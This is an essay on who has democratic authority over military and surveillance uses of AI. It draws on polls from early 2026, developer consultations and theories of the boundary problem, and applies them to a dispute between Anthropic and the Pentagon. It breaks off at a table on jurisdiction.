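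"The people" could mean three groups. A system's users are those who have an account or use it at work. Poll respondents are a sample of citizens who give their opinions without discussing them first. Members of a deliberating panel are also a sample, but they hear evidence and argue for hours or days before they answer. The table applies the four questions for a mandate to each group.

| Question | Users | Poll respondents | Deliberating panel |
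|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised them? | Nobody; they chose a product | Nobody; a pollster picked them | Usually only the organiser |
| Does that cover the matter? | It covers their own use | No, they only state an opinion | It covers whatever the organiser asked |
| Can the public withdraw it? | No | No | No, and the panel usually dissolves once it reports |
| Do they overlap with the people affected? | Hardly, for surveillance and weapons | Well, but only within the country polled | As well as the sample allows |

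None of them has a mandate at present, though a legislature or a referendum could give one to a panel.

### The polls of early 2026

Wiblin's figure comes from a survey YouGov ran for *The Economist* between March 6 and 9, just after the Pentagon designated Anthropic. YouGov asked 1,563 adult US citizens which of two statements was closer to their view. *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 44% sided with letting AI companies "restrict how their AI tools are used" in military work, while 25% thought the military should be able to use the tools "any way it wants". The full results (YouGov, 2026) list another 32% as not sure.

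Several other organisations polled Americans between February 25 and March 12. ITIF, a technology think tank, commissioned the first of these polls, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), before Anthropic's deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March. Two advocacy groups, neither of them neutral, also published polls. Demand Progress published *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), and Americans for Responsible Innovation published *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation, according to Rocco's *New Poll* (2026).

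| Poll | Dates and sample | What people chose between | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 6–9; 1,563 adult citizens | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI any way it wants | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Morning Consult for ITIF | February 25; 1,976 adults | Companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53–29 | 58% for companies | 43% for companies |
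| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |
| Demand Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Whether the government should be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | 53% against | – | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | What the government should do if a company refuses surveillance or autonomous weapons | Negotiate 41%, ban the company 16%, require the uses 12% | – | – |

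Every pollster who offered a straight choice between companies and the military found more people on the companies' side, but the parties disagree sharply. In Change Research's poll, Republicans preferred Hegseth to Anthropic by more than four to one, although Change Research wrote in its summary that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". Independents preferred Anthropic by 60% to 17%.

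Republicans' answers also depended on the question. In the ITIF survey, 65% of them agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. But 54% supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a company should follow its conscience and that the state may sometimes overrule it, so we can't infer what Republicans want from either number alone.

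The answer options affected the results too. When Change Research also asked a general question with a middle option, 42% thought the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise, and only 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology without the company's agreement. The Americans for Responsible Innovation poll did not include buying from another supplier as an answer, though most people in the dispute regarded it as the obvious remedy. Respondents who favoured it had to choose between negotiating, forcing the company, banning it from doing business in the United States, and "not sure".

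More seriously, YouGov's question offered a choice between companies and the military and left out Congress. Many people who answered "something else" in Change Research's poll called for congressional oversight. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and 25% did not know. Many of the 44% in YouGov's poll may therefore have just wanted somebody to limit the Pentagon, so their answers don't establish that they want developers to set military policy.

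Most respondents also knew little about the subject. In the ITIF survey, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Awareness probably rose after the President's ban two days later, but a third of YouGov's respondents still had no opinion in March.

### Evidence on the other side

The Pentagon's best polling evidence comes from questions that mention threats. In 2025, Gallup found that Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons by 48% to 39%, but that 53% were in favour if other countries built them first. Under that condition, strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives the sample as 3,128 adults, surveyed between April 25 and May 5. The question that mentions other countries is arguably the more realistic one, since the Pentagon's main argument for such weapons is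 that rivals are working on them.

Polls on surveillance show a similar pattern. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze" citizens' communications and movements, and 62% said no and 24% said yes. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults later in March about the military's use of AI "in surveillance for security purposes", and 45% were in favour and 44% against. Quinnipiac's interviewers phoned random numbers, while most of the other polls were online. That may explain part of the difference, but the wording probably explains more. Both descriptions could fit the same programme, and officials and critics would argue about which one was fair.

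People who expect AI to be good for society are another exception. They favoured the military over the companies by 45% to 40% in YouGov's poll, but they were only 16% of the sample.

The public agrees most on who should make the final decision to kill. Fox News reports that 93% of voters want a human to make it, including at least nine in ten Republicans, although 52% of Republicans are comfortable with autonomous weapons. Quinnipiac's respondents opposed, 51% to 36%, using AI to select military targets. If Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare means that a person must approve each strike, it is close to what nearly all voters want. It is less popular if it means that the country shouldn't build autonomous weapons at all.

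### What a poll can settle

Hegseth's appeal to the American people could mean that Americans want the restrictions gone, or that their elected leaders should decide. The polls are good evidence against the first claim but do not bear on the second, because leaders can have the authority to do something unpopular. Wiblin's question is a fair reply to an official who claims to know what the public wants, but it does not show that Anthropic has any authority of its own.

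If, after a terrorist attack, 60% of Americans wanted AI to search everyone's location records, Anthropic would presumably keep its restriction, since its reasons (unreliable models and outdated law) would be unchanged. Anyone who thinks it would be right to do so can't base the company's claim on the March 2026 polls.

The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* argues that the administration's demand for all lawful uses goes against public opinion, because 80% of adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slows development. But a preference for government rules supports an Act of Congress at least as much as it supports a clause in a company's contract. ITIF, which paid for one of the polls most favourable to Anthropic, has also published the case for Congress stepping in.

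### Users as a constituency

Unlike poll respondents, users can cost a developer money. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on February 27 and an amendment to it on March 2. In the week after the deal, Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Claude had passed ChatGPT in American phone-app downloads for the first time, as consumers sided with Anthropic. The Watchdog's *OpenAI and Anthropic’s Negotiations with The Pentagon* attributes the amendment to a backlash from users. Many non-users were complaining too, so it is hard to know how much the downloads mattered. But if they did matter, customers helped change the terms of a military contract within days, while Congress has spent the rest of the year on the same subject without passing a law.

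There are better reasons than speed for giving users a say. They deal with a model's rules every day and are often the first to find out that a rule doesn't work, as the CDC's staff did in 2025. They also live all over the world, and Abiri observes that Claude operates in dozens of countries with values that a team in San Francisco chose. A nurse in Nairobi who uses Claude at work can't vote for Congress and doesn't sit on Anthropic's board, but she would have a say in any decision that Anthropic put to its users.

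However, the Pentagon was the user of Claude Gov, so if users should decide what a system may do, its wish to use the system for everything lawful ought to have prevailed. The two restrictions protect Americans whose records an agency might search and people whom a weapon might kill, and they may never have opened the app. Even the consumer product's users are self-selected, since they like it enough to use it. In YouGov's poll, 22% of Americans used AI regularly. These regular users expected AI to help society by 39% to 26%, while the public as a whole expected harm by 47% to 16%. A vote among users would overrepresent the optimists, who were also the most inclined to let the military do what it wants.

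### Leaving compared with voting

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how members respond when they are dissatisfied with an organisation. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Leaving is quick and needs nobody's permission, but the organisation learns only that something is wrong. For example, a person who deletes ChatGPT may object to autonomous weapons or to the price. Complaining can include a reason, but it takes effort, and the organisation can ignore it.

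Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. If everyone who dislikes OpenAI's military work moves to Claude, OpenAI's remaining users will be those who don't mind it, and a survey of them would show approval.

Customers, unlike voters, don't have equal influence. A bank that buys licences for 50,000 employees can get a rule changed with one phone call, while a student on a free plan may save the developer money by leaving. Leaving also puts pressure on a developer only if users have an alternative. And someone who downloads Claude hasn't necessarily left ChatGPT, since people can use both.

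Companies can let users vote on their policies, as Facebook once did. From 2009, its users could vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012, Facebook proposed abolishing these votes. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal in December, and 88% opposed it, but Facebook had roughly a billion users, so turnout was under 0.1% and the company went ahead. Such a low turnout is a poor mandate, which supports Facebook's decision, but Facebook had also chosen the threshold and the question, and could end the votes when it liked.

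Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, conclude that democratic structures need renovating, not that customers should look for a more ethical company. Switching to Claude rewards Anthropic for a decision it can reverse and gives the customer no say in the next one.

### When developers consult the public

Developers have also asked samples of the public to help write the rules their models follow. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-known early exercise in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic conceded that a few developers were setting models' values with little opportunity for public input. The organisers invited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution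 from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. Its software sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and finds statements that all the groups support. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the project, describes how the organisers turned these statements into a constitution and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. That model was for research. Anthropic was free to reject the whole constitution, and only one clause reached a released Claude model.

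Selecting for agreement is a reasonable way to find rules that few people will resent, but it leaves out the questions that divide the public, which are the ones where a developer most needs authority. Asking people for chatbot rules is also not a good way to find out whether an army may use the same technology to choose targets.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that the company began with pilot studies of around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a larger effort, in which more than 1,000 people living in 19 countries compared possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI checked their preferences against the Spec and found that they largely matched. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided for itself which disagreements to act on, and adopted some changes.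 It made these changes to the Spec, so their effect on a model depended on later training.

A sample of a thousand people across 19 countries averages about 53 per country, which is too few to measure opinion in any one country. It can reveal a rule that many people dislike, which seems to be how OpenAI used it, but it can't show that Kenyans or Mexicans have consented to a rule.

Other projects have asked people to talk to one another before giving their views. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefings, discussed in small groups how chatbots should behave, questioned experts and then answered a survey. At a forum in late 2025 involving several AI companies, people in India and the United States gave their views on how AI agents should act on users' behalf.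 The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI every few months and react to one another's answers. None of these projects required developers to change their models.

In all of these consultations, the organisers chose the questions and the participants, and decided how to use the results. On the Democracy Levels scale, the consultations inform a company's decision without binding it. Abiri also worries that the more thoroughly a company's constitution covers a subject, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open. Public consultation could make this worse, because a developer can tell legislators that it has already asked the people. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost substantially less than reacting to regulation or losing the public's trust. That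 argument may persuade a board, but it also gives critics reason to suspect that some companies want consultation instead of regulation.

### Lafont's objection to deliberating panels

The natural remedy is to make the panel's decision binding. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) would keep simple consultation for low-risk uses of AI and give affected groups a veto over high-risk ones, though they admit it is unclear how to identify a community's legitimate representatives.

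In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a binding panel would be undemocratic even if its members were perfectly representative. She argues that citizens should be able to see the laws they obey as their own, which requires that they can be brought to accept the reasons for them. Suppose the public opposes autonomous weapons by 60% to 40%, and a panel of 100 people starts with the same split. If the panel kept that view, a poll would do just as well. But suppose that after a month of evidence the panel supports the weapons by 55 to 45, because its members have learned things that the rest of the public has not. If the government then follows the panel, everyone outside it has to defer blindly to strangers they can't remove, without knowing whether they would have changed their own minds too.

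James Fishkin, who runs the Stanford lab and invented this kind of exercise, replies that a panel shows what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to learn about and discuss the subject. That seems a better guide than the opinions of people who have heard nothing about it. But a panel doesn't show what the public thinks now. If 15 members of the panel changed their minds for good reasons, the government can publish those reasons and try to persuade everyone else.

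A second reply is that citizens already defer to people who know more than they do. Few voters read defence bills, and they let legislators study them instead. Lafont answers that voters choose legislators partly for their known views and can vote them out. This is right, but it justifies less deference than most legislatures receive, since a senator who votes for a huge defence package isn't much easier to hold responsible than a panel that has disbanded.

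The third reply, made by Hélène Landemore and others, is that the public can authorise a panel or vote on its proposals. In 2004, a randomly selected assembly in British Columbia recommended a new electoral system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported the change, short of the 60% the government required. When the province voted again in 2009, only 39% did. If the assembly's decision had been binding, it would have imposed a system that most voters rejected in 2009. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, and 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change in 2018. The Irish assembly helped the public and politicians think through a subject that parties had avoided, and the referendum gave the change its democratic mandate.

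This answers Lafont well, but a developer can't do it, because developers can't call referendums. A developer that binds itself to a panel hands power to people whom nobody else authorised. That hardly matters for a rule about a chatbot's tone, because anyone who dislikes the result can use another chatbot, but it matters a great deal for surveillance, because the people under surveillance can't opt out.

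Lafont would let panels challenge existing laws, put neglected subjects on the agenda and warn the public when its opinion rests on a mistake, as long as the decision is made through ordinary politics. Such a panel could spend a month studying AI analysis of purchased data, with classified briefings for members who got clearance, then publish its reasons and ask Congress for a recorded vote.

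## People abroad: who belongs to the deciding public

A recorded vote in Congress would give Americans a say over how their government uses AI. But the people American forces strike, and many of those whose messages American agencies read, live abroad and cannot vote for Congress. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* what voice the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives to those "likely to be on the receiving end" of the technology. Neither side had much of an answer, since Hegseth appealed to the American people and one of Anthropic's two restrictions protects only Americans.

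### Why a vote can't settle who may vote

In 2014, Scotland held a referendum on leaving the United Kingdom. French citizens living in Glasgow could vote, but Scots living in London could not. The organisers could have held an earlier vote on whether to include the rest of the UK, but they would first have had to decide who could vote in that one, and any vote to settle that would have raised the same question. In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem. He concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, because a democratic procedure needs a list of voters before it can start.

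One response is to let each country decide for itself who may take part, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter suggested in 1942. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, cites Robert Dahl's reply that this leads to absurdities. The American South stopped Black citizens from voting, and on Schumpeter's view we could not call it undemocratic for doing so. Song adds that Whelan's conclusion follows only if democracy is merely a procedure. If there are reasons to value democracy, such as people's equal standing, those reasons may also determine who should take part. Theorists who have taken this approach have reached three quite different answers.

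### Everyone affected

The broadest answer is the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its most thorough defender is the philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Goodin points out that the obvious reading of the principle is circular. Whether a decision about air strikes affects people in Tehran depends on what the decision is, which depends on who gets to make it. He therefore includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible vote, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts as an ideal that there should be no limit on who votes, though there should be some limits on what they vote about.

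Equal votes for everyone would give a person with a trivial interest as much power as a person whose life is at stake. Some defenders of the all-affected principle would therefore weight votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare this with a proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let them spread it over decisions as they like. The principle remains just as radical when votes are weighted by stakes. Song points out that if an American trade decision affected Latin Americans' basic needs but only minor interests of US citizens, Latin Americans would get the larger say.

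The main objection is that having an interest in a decision doesn't usually give anyone a right to make it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of job applicants. The result may matter more to them than to anyone else, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. The same goes for employees of companies bidding for a government contract. Anthropic's staff had a large stake in the Pentagon's choice of supplier but no claim to vote on it. According to Miller, affected people can normally demand only that whoever decides gives their interests due consideration.

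This is convincing for job applicants, because a good committee is impartial between them. But a defence ministry favours its own soldiers over the people it is bombing, and is expected to. So Miller's objection may defeat the claim to a vote, but someone still has to make sure the people being bombed get due consideration.

### Everyone subjected

The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) derives it from personal autonomy. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, so it needs a justification. Abizadeh thinks liberals are satisfied if a good justification exists, even if an enlightened autocrat wrote the law, but democrats also want the people under coercion to have taken part in the process that authorised the coercion.

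Abizadeh applies this to borders. He argues that guards, fences and deportations coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so a state must justify its border controls to both. He concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded" and that democrats should support international institutions in which foreigners can take part, though he admits that hardly any exist.

His distinction between coercive acts and coercive threats is useful for assessing Anthropic's restrictions. A coercive act directly removes options, usually by physical force, while a coercive threat announces a penalty for choosing one. A missile strike is clearly a coercive act, and a drone that circles a town for weeks is at least a threat. Secret surveillance is harder to classify. If an agency reads a woman's messages and she never finds out, she has lost no options and nobody has threatened her. She becomes subject to coercion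 if the agency passes her name to the police or puts her on a target list. She may come close to it if she only suspects the surveillance and stops talking to journalists. The all-subjected principle therefore supports foreigners' claims about weapons much better than their claims about surveillance, while the all-affected principle covers both.

Critics of the all-subjected principle doubt that it is narrower. Goodin points out that states now criminalize some conduct, such as terrorism and drug trafficking, wherever it happens, so almost everyone is formally subject to American law. Miller replies that few non-Americans have ever noticed being subject to it. In his view, subjection entitles someone to a vote only when a whole body of laws shapes their life by opening some options and closing others.

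Miller himself criticises the principle for taking for granted how far a government's decisions should extend. He separates the domain of a decision (where and to whom it applies) from its constituency (who makes it) and its scope (what it may be about). When the domain is wider than the constituency, one remedy is to let more people vote, and another is to shrink the domain. Miller thinks states should stop extending their legal powers abroad, except when necessary for self-defence, and make reciprocal agreements instead.

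That answer seems sensible for most surveillance of friendly countries, but it is less satisfying for people under attack. A four-day bombing campaign can kill people without shaping their lives through a body of laws. If the war is genuinely defensive, Miller's approach gives them no vote and no exemption. If it isn't, the government should not be attacking them at all, with or without AI. Dorsey and colleagues consider the American and Israeli strikes on Iran illegal aggression, and on that view it would be strange to offer Iranians a vote on how the attacker's software works.

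### Publics bounded by the state

Song and Miller both argue that existing states are usually the right place for democracy. They reason that democracy requires political equality, which in turn needs a fairly stable group of people who feel some solidarity with one another.

If every decision had its own electorate, people might never vote with the same group again, so they would have little reason to compromise now in the hope that others would compromise later. Representatives would not know in advance whom they represented, and much of politics would be about who gets to vote. Anyone governing AI this way would have to define a new electorate for each new model or use. A single world electorate would be stable, but each member would have almost no influence, and if the world government were corrupt, nobody could move elsewhere to escape it. Miller adds that over many votes in a stable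 group, most people will be on the winning side fairly often, which makes a loss on one issue easier to accept.

These are good reasons to hold elections within states. But they don't show that an election in one state gives its government authority over people in another. Abizadeh similarly argues that people who say a nation has a right to decide for itself have already assumed who the "self" is, which is the question at issue. Fung and Gray, introducing a collection on the all-affected principle, note that a democracy organized by territory gives affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests.

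Song recognises the problem and suggests several partial remedies. States can limit themselves by treaty. Two countries could give each other seats in their legislatures, as Philippe Schmitter has proposed, or let each other's representatives speak there without voting, as Miller proposed in 2009. Randomly chosen citizens of both countries could deliberate together about a shared problem. Song warns that powerful states might treat such arrangements as token gestures. They would also be hard to set up between enemies, though an American ally worried about surveillance could make good use of a right to speak in Congress.

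### What is known about Claude's use abroad

The evidence that Claude was used in Venezuela comes largely from anonymous sources. On February 13, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic told Fox News Digital that it could not comment on whether any specific operation had used Claude, according to the radio station WFMD. The D.C. Circuit later described a contract dispute arising from the operation, which makes it more likely that Claude was used in some way.

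What Claude did there is much less clear. The Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, mentions that AI tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. A Guardian account reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction* gives the Venezuelan defence ministry's figure of 83 dead. That figure covers the whole raid, so it doesn't show whether Claude contributed to any of the deaths. The same account mentions Anthropic's ban on using Claude for violent ends, but the ban is part of the company's general terms, not the Pentagon's.

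The evidence about Iran is firmer. AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the US government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. It also describes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that Maven, the military's targeting platform, had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Stanley said Maven now used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Maven had originally run on Claude. The Justice Department had a reason to make Grok sound important, because it filed the statement to defend the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. The figure of 2,000 also covers the whole platform, so it doesn't establish what any model contributed to any particular strike.

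One of those strikes hit an elementary school in Minab on February 28, killing an estimated 120 children. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. He plausibly did not know, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with its models. Claude may have played no part in choosing the school.

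In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence data for it through Maven.

### What the two restrictions do for foreigners

Anthropic's restriction on surveillance applies only within the United States. In its February statement, the company objected to domestic mass surveillance but supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". When someone posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter from outside the United States asked whether the company thought mass surveillance of everyone else was "just fine".

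Anthropic's argument that surveillance undermines democracy at home explains part of the difference. A foreign agency usually can't arrest the people it watches, and they don't vote in its country. But it can damage their democracy. For example, an American agency could map an opposition party in an allied country and give the results to the government there. Two governments could also watch each other's citizens and trade what they find. If every developer protected only its own country's citizens, people everywhere would be open to surveillance by every government except their own, and their own could ask its allies for the information.

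A requirement that uses be lawful also protects foreigners less than Americans. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant. An all-lawful-uses clause therefore leaves Americans with constitutional protection that most people abroad lack, and Anthropic's restriction adds to the protection Americans already have.

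The restriction on autonomous warfare has no such limit. Since the United States fights its wars abroad, most of the people it might save are foreign, although Anthropic's statement mentions the danger to "America's warfighters and civilians". But the restriction only requires a person to make the final decision, so Claude may still help find and rank targets. Hitting 2,000 targets in 96 hours means one about every three minutes. Many officers can work at once, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target. Still, Dorsey and colleagues cite a decade of research suggesting that people exercise less moral judgement when they work inside systems that treat the machine as the authority. They doubt that language models should have any role in targeting decisions for the foreseeable future.

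So a family in Iran could have gained one thing from Anthropic's restrictions, which was that a person would approve the strike.

### What a US mandate is worth abroad

A person in Tehran elected neither Trump nor Amodei. She did not authorise the Pentagon's decisions and doesn't belong to the public that can withdraw them. Waldron and Christiano both argue that a democratic decision deserves respect because everyone had an equal say in making it. She had no say, so this reason doesn't apply to her. On Pettit's view, the Pentagon dominates her. A US election can give Americans, but not her, a reason to accept their government's decision to use autonomous weapons.

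The mandate can still help her, but only when Americans happen to take her side. An elected government has to answer to voters, and some of them care about foreigners. The Senate Democrats who held up the defence bill over Iran may have had such voters in mind. But she could not have made the senators do it, and she can't vote them out if they lose interest.

A vote might not help her much more. Miller points out that people who want to expand an electorate often assume the newcomers will change the result. If Iranians had seats in Congress, they would be a small minority, and American members who resented their presence might take a harder line.

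None of this gives Anthropic a mandate either. Its restriction on autonomous weapons may protect Iranians, but they didn't ask for it and could not stop the company from dropping it. If legitimacy abroad required a vote there, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would have it. Anthropic has an easier case, though, because withholding a tool requires much less authority than using one against somebody.

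### Counting the same dispute in different ways

The choice of public can reverse the majority, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer bans the use of its system in autonomous weapons, and voters in its home country oppose the ban by 60 to 40. The system has 1 billion users. The 150 million at home split the same way as the voters, but 70% of the 850 million abroad favour the ban, so 65.5% of all users favour it.

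| Invented group | Favour the ban | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million users at home | 60 million | 90 million |
| 850 million users abroad | 595 million | 255 million |
| All 1,000 million users | 655 million (65.5%) | 345 million (34.5%) |

The home government can correctly say that the people have rejected the ban, and the developer can correctly say that nearly two-thirds of its users support it. Suppose also that the home country's army would use the weapons in a country of 50 million people, only 5 million of whom use the system.

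| View of the demos | Whose say counts | What the invented numbers establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded by the state | Home voters | The ban loses, 60 to 40 |
| All-affected, with equal votes | Everyone whom any outcome might affect, whether or not they use the system | Little, because the user count leaves out most of the world |
| All-affected, with votes weighted by stakes | Mainly the 50 million, and the soldiers whom the weapons might replace | Little, because nobody has asked most of the 50 million |
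| All-subjected | The 50 million, and home citizens, who must pay for the weapons and obey the government | The home result is only part of the count |

The 65.5% isn't decisive under any view of who belongs to the deciding public. It includes a Norwegian who uses the system to write emails and will never see the weapons, and it leaves out 45 million people who might see them. The figure still suggests that opinion abroad differs from opinion at home, which is worth knowing before a government claims to speak for "the people".

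The same numbers can be used to work out how strongly a government would have to favour its own citizens for the home majority to win. If the home users stand for the home electorate, and each person abroad counts as a fraction *w* of a person at home, the ban has 60 + 595*w* million votes in favour and 90 + 255*w* million against. It wins if *w* is above 30/340, or about 0.09. A government that counted each citizen ten times as heavily as a foreigner would still have to keep the ban, but one that counted each citizen twelve times as heavily could drop it. When most of the people in the count live abroad, even a strong preference for citizens may not be enough for the home majority to win. To drop the ban, the government has to claim either that foreigners count for almost nothing or that this kind of decision shouldn't be settled by adding up preferences.

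The second claim is often right. Suppose the ban had instead protected home citizens from mass surveillance, and the users abroad wanted to abolish it because it made the system more expensive. Hardly anyone would think 595 million foreigners should be able to vote away the privacy of people at home. People abroad have a claim in the weapons case because some of them might die, and they would have the same claim if there were only a thousand of them.

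### Claims that fall short of a vote

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti takes a middle position. He argues that states should remain sovereign, but that each is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people. He gives three reasons. Self-determination loses its value if other countries' decisions control people's lives. Governments must recognise everyone's equal moral worth, so they must justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everybody, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes others an explanation.

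The duties that follow are deliberately modest, and a state may still put its own citizens first. It must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy, give those affected a voice in the process, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some losses. These duties apply to legislatures, executives and courts, even if other states don't reciprocate.

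For surveillance, this could mean limits on how long an agency keeps data about foreigners whom it doesn't suspect of anything, and a way for them to complain. One precedent is the Data Protection Review Court, which President Joe Biden created in 2022 to hear complaints about American surveillance from people in approved countries, mostly in Europe. The court tells every complainant that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which or whether the person was under surveillance at all. Even this is more than Anthropic's contract offered to people abroad.

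No army can consult its targets before a strike, but foreigners could have a voice earlier, when the government writes the general rules. The Pentagon could publish a draft of its directive on autonomous weapons and invite comments from foreign governments, aid agencies and people who have lived through air campaigns. After a strike that kills civilians, their families could receive an explanation and a way to seek compensation. American law can also protect people abroad without giving them a say. The accuracy condition on waivers in Slotkin's bill, for example, would mainly protect foreigners.

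Benvenisti would not consider it enough to protect outsiders. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he objects to treating them "as objects rather than as agents", however good the intentions. He was criticizing well-meaning states, but the criticism also applies to Anthropic, which decided for itself which dangers to people abroad were serious enough to forbid. It forbade autonomous killing and permitted foreign surveillance, and people abroad might have ranked the two differently.

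The idea of trusteeship has gained some legal support. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, notes that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court was discussing what states owe to future generations, so its opinion applies at most indirectly to surveillance or war. The duties are also vague where precision matters most, because a state that decides for itself which duties impose no burden can call any restraint on its army too burdensome, and much of the evidence will be secret.

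### Priority for citizens, above all in war

The Pentagon's best reply is that governments exist to protect particular people. Americans pay for their armed forces, serve in them and obey the laws that support them, and most have no other government to protect them. A president who gave an enemy's interests the same weight as theirs would betray them. In a war, people on the other side also have an interest in American forces failing. Miller calls such interests "sinister", meaning opposed to those of most of the group that a person wants to join, and thinks that people who have them have no claim to membership.

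CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes Anthropic's disclosure that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. A global vote of Claude's users on military restrictions would therefore include people abroad who are trying to kill Americans.

This is a very good argument against giving an enemy a vote, but it doesn't show that foreigners' interests count for nothing. Parents may spend far more on their own child than on a neighbour's, but they may not injure the neighbour's child to benefit their own. Similarly, the laws of war let an army try to win, but require it to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and avoid harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain. These rules protect civilians of any nationality.

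The hard cases are those in which saving lives on one side means losing lives on the other. Suppose an autonomous weapon would save ten American soldiers but kill fifty more foreign civilians than human soldiers would, because it misidentifies people. Home voters might reasonably prefer it, since they know the soldiers and will never meet the civilians. Priority for citizens gives the government some reason to agree with them, though people disagree about how much. But an election in which only the soldiers' families could vote, and not the civilians', is poor evidence that saving ten soldiers justifies killing fifty more civilians. A government that relies on such a mandate has more reason to let someone who doesn't depend on those votes check its judgement.

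The case for putting Americans first is also weaker outside war. Reading the messages of millions of people in a friendly country, in case a few are of interest, doesn't protect Americans the way shooting down a missile does. Anthropic has less justification than the government for putting Americans first, because Americans don't elect the company or fund it through taxes, and it sells Claude around the world. Anthropic could extend its surveillance restriction to the general population of allied democracies and still permit intelligence work against specific foreign threats.

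A government can also give its citizens priority and still explain its actions afterwards. The Pentagon could publish an account of how the school in Minab became a target, including the software's role, and leave out anything that would endanger its troops.

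## One system in many jurisdictions

A man in Toronto uploads a photograph of a former colleague to an app and asks for a nude version. The app, run by an Indian company, sends the request to a server in Singapore, where a model trained by a San Francisco developer makes the picture. The colleague lives in Lyon. Five countries therefore have some claim to govern what happened.

| Country | Connection | Claim | What it can do without help |
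|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The user | It may govern what people do on its territory | Prosecute the man, or block the app in Canada |
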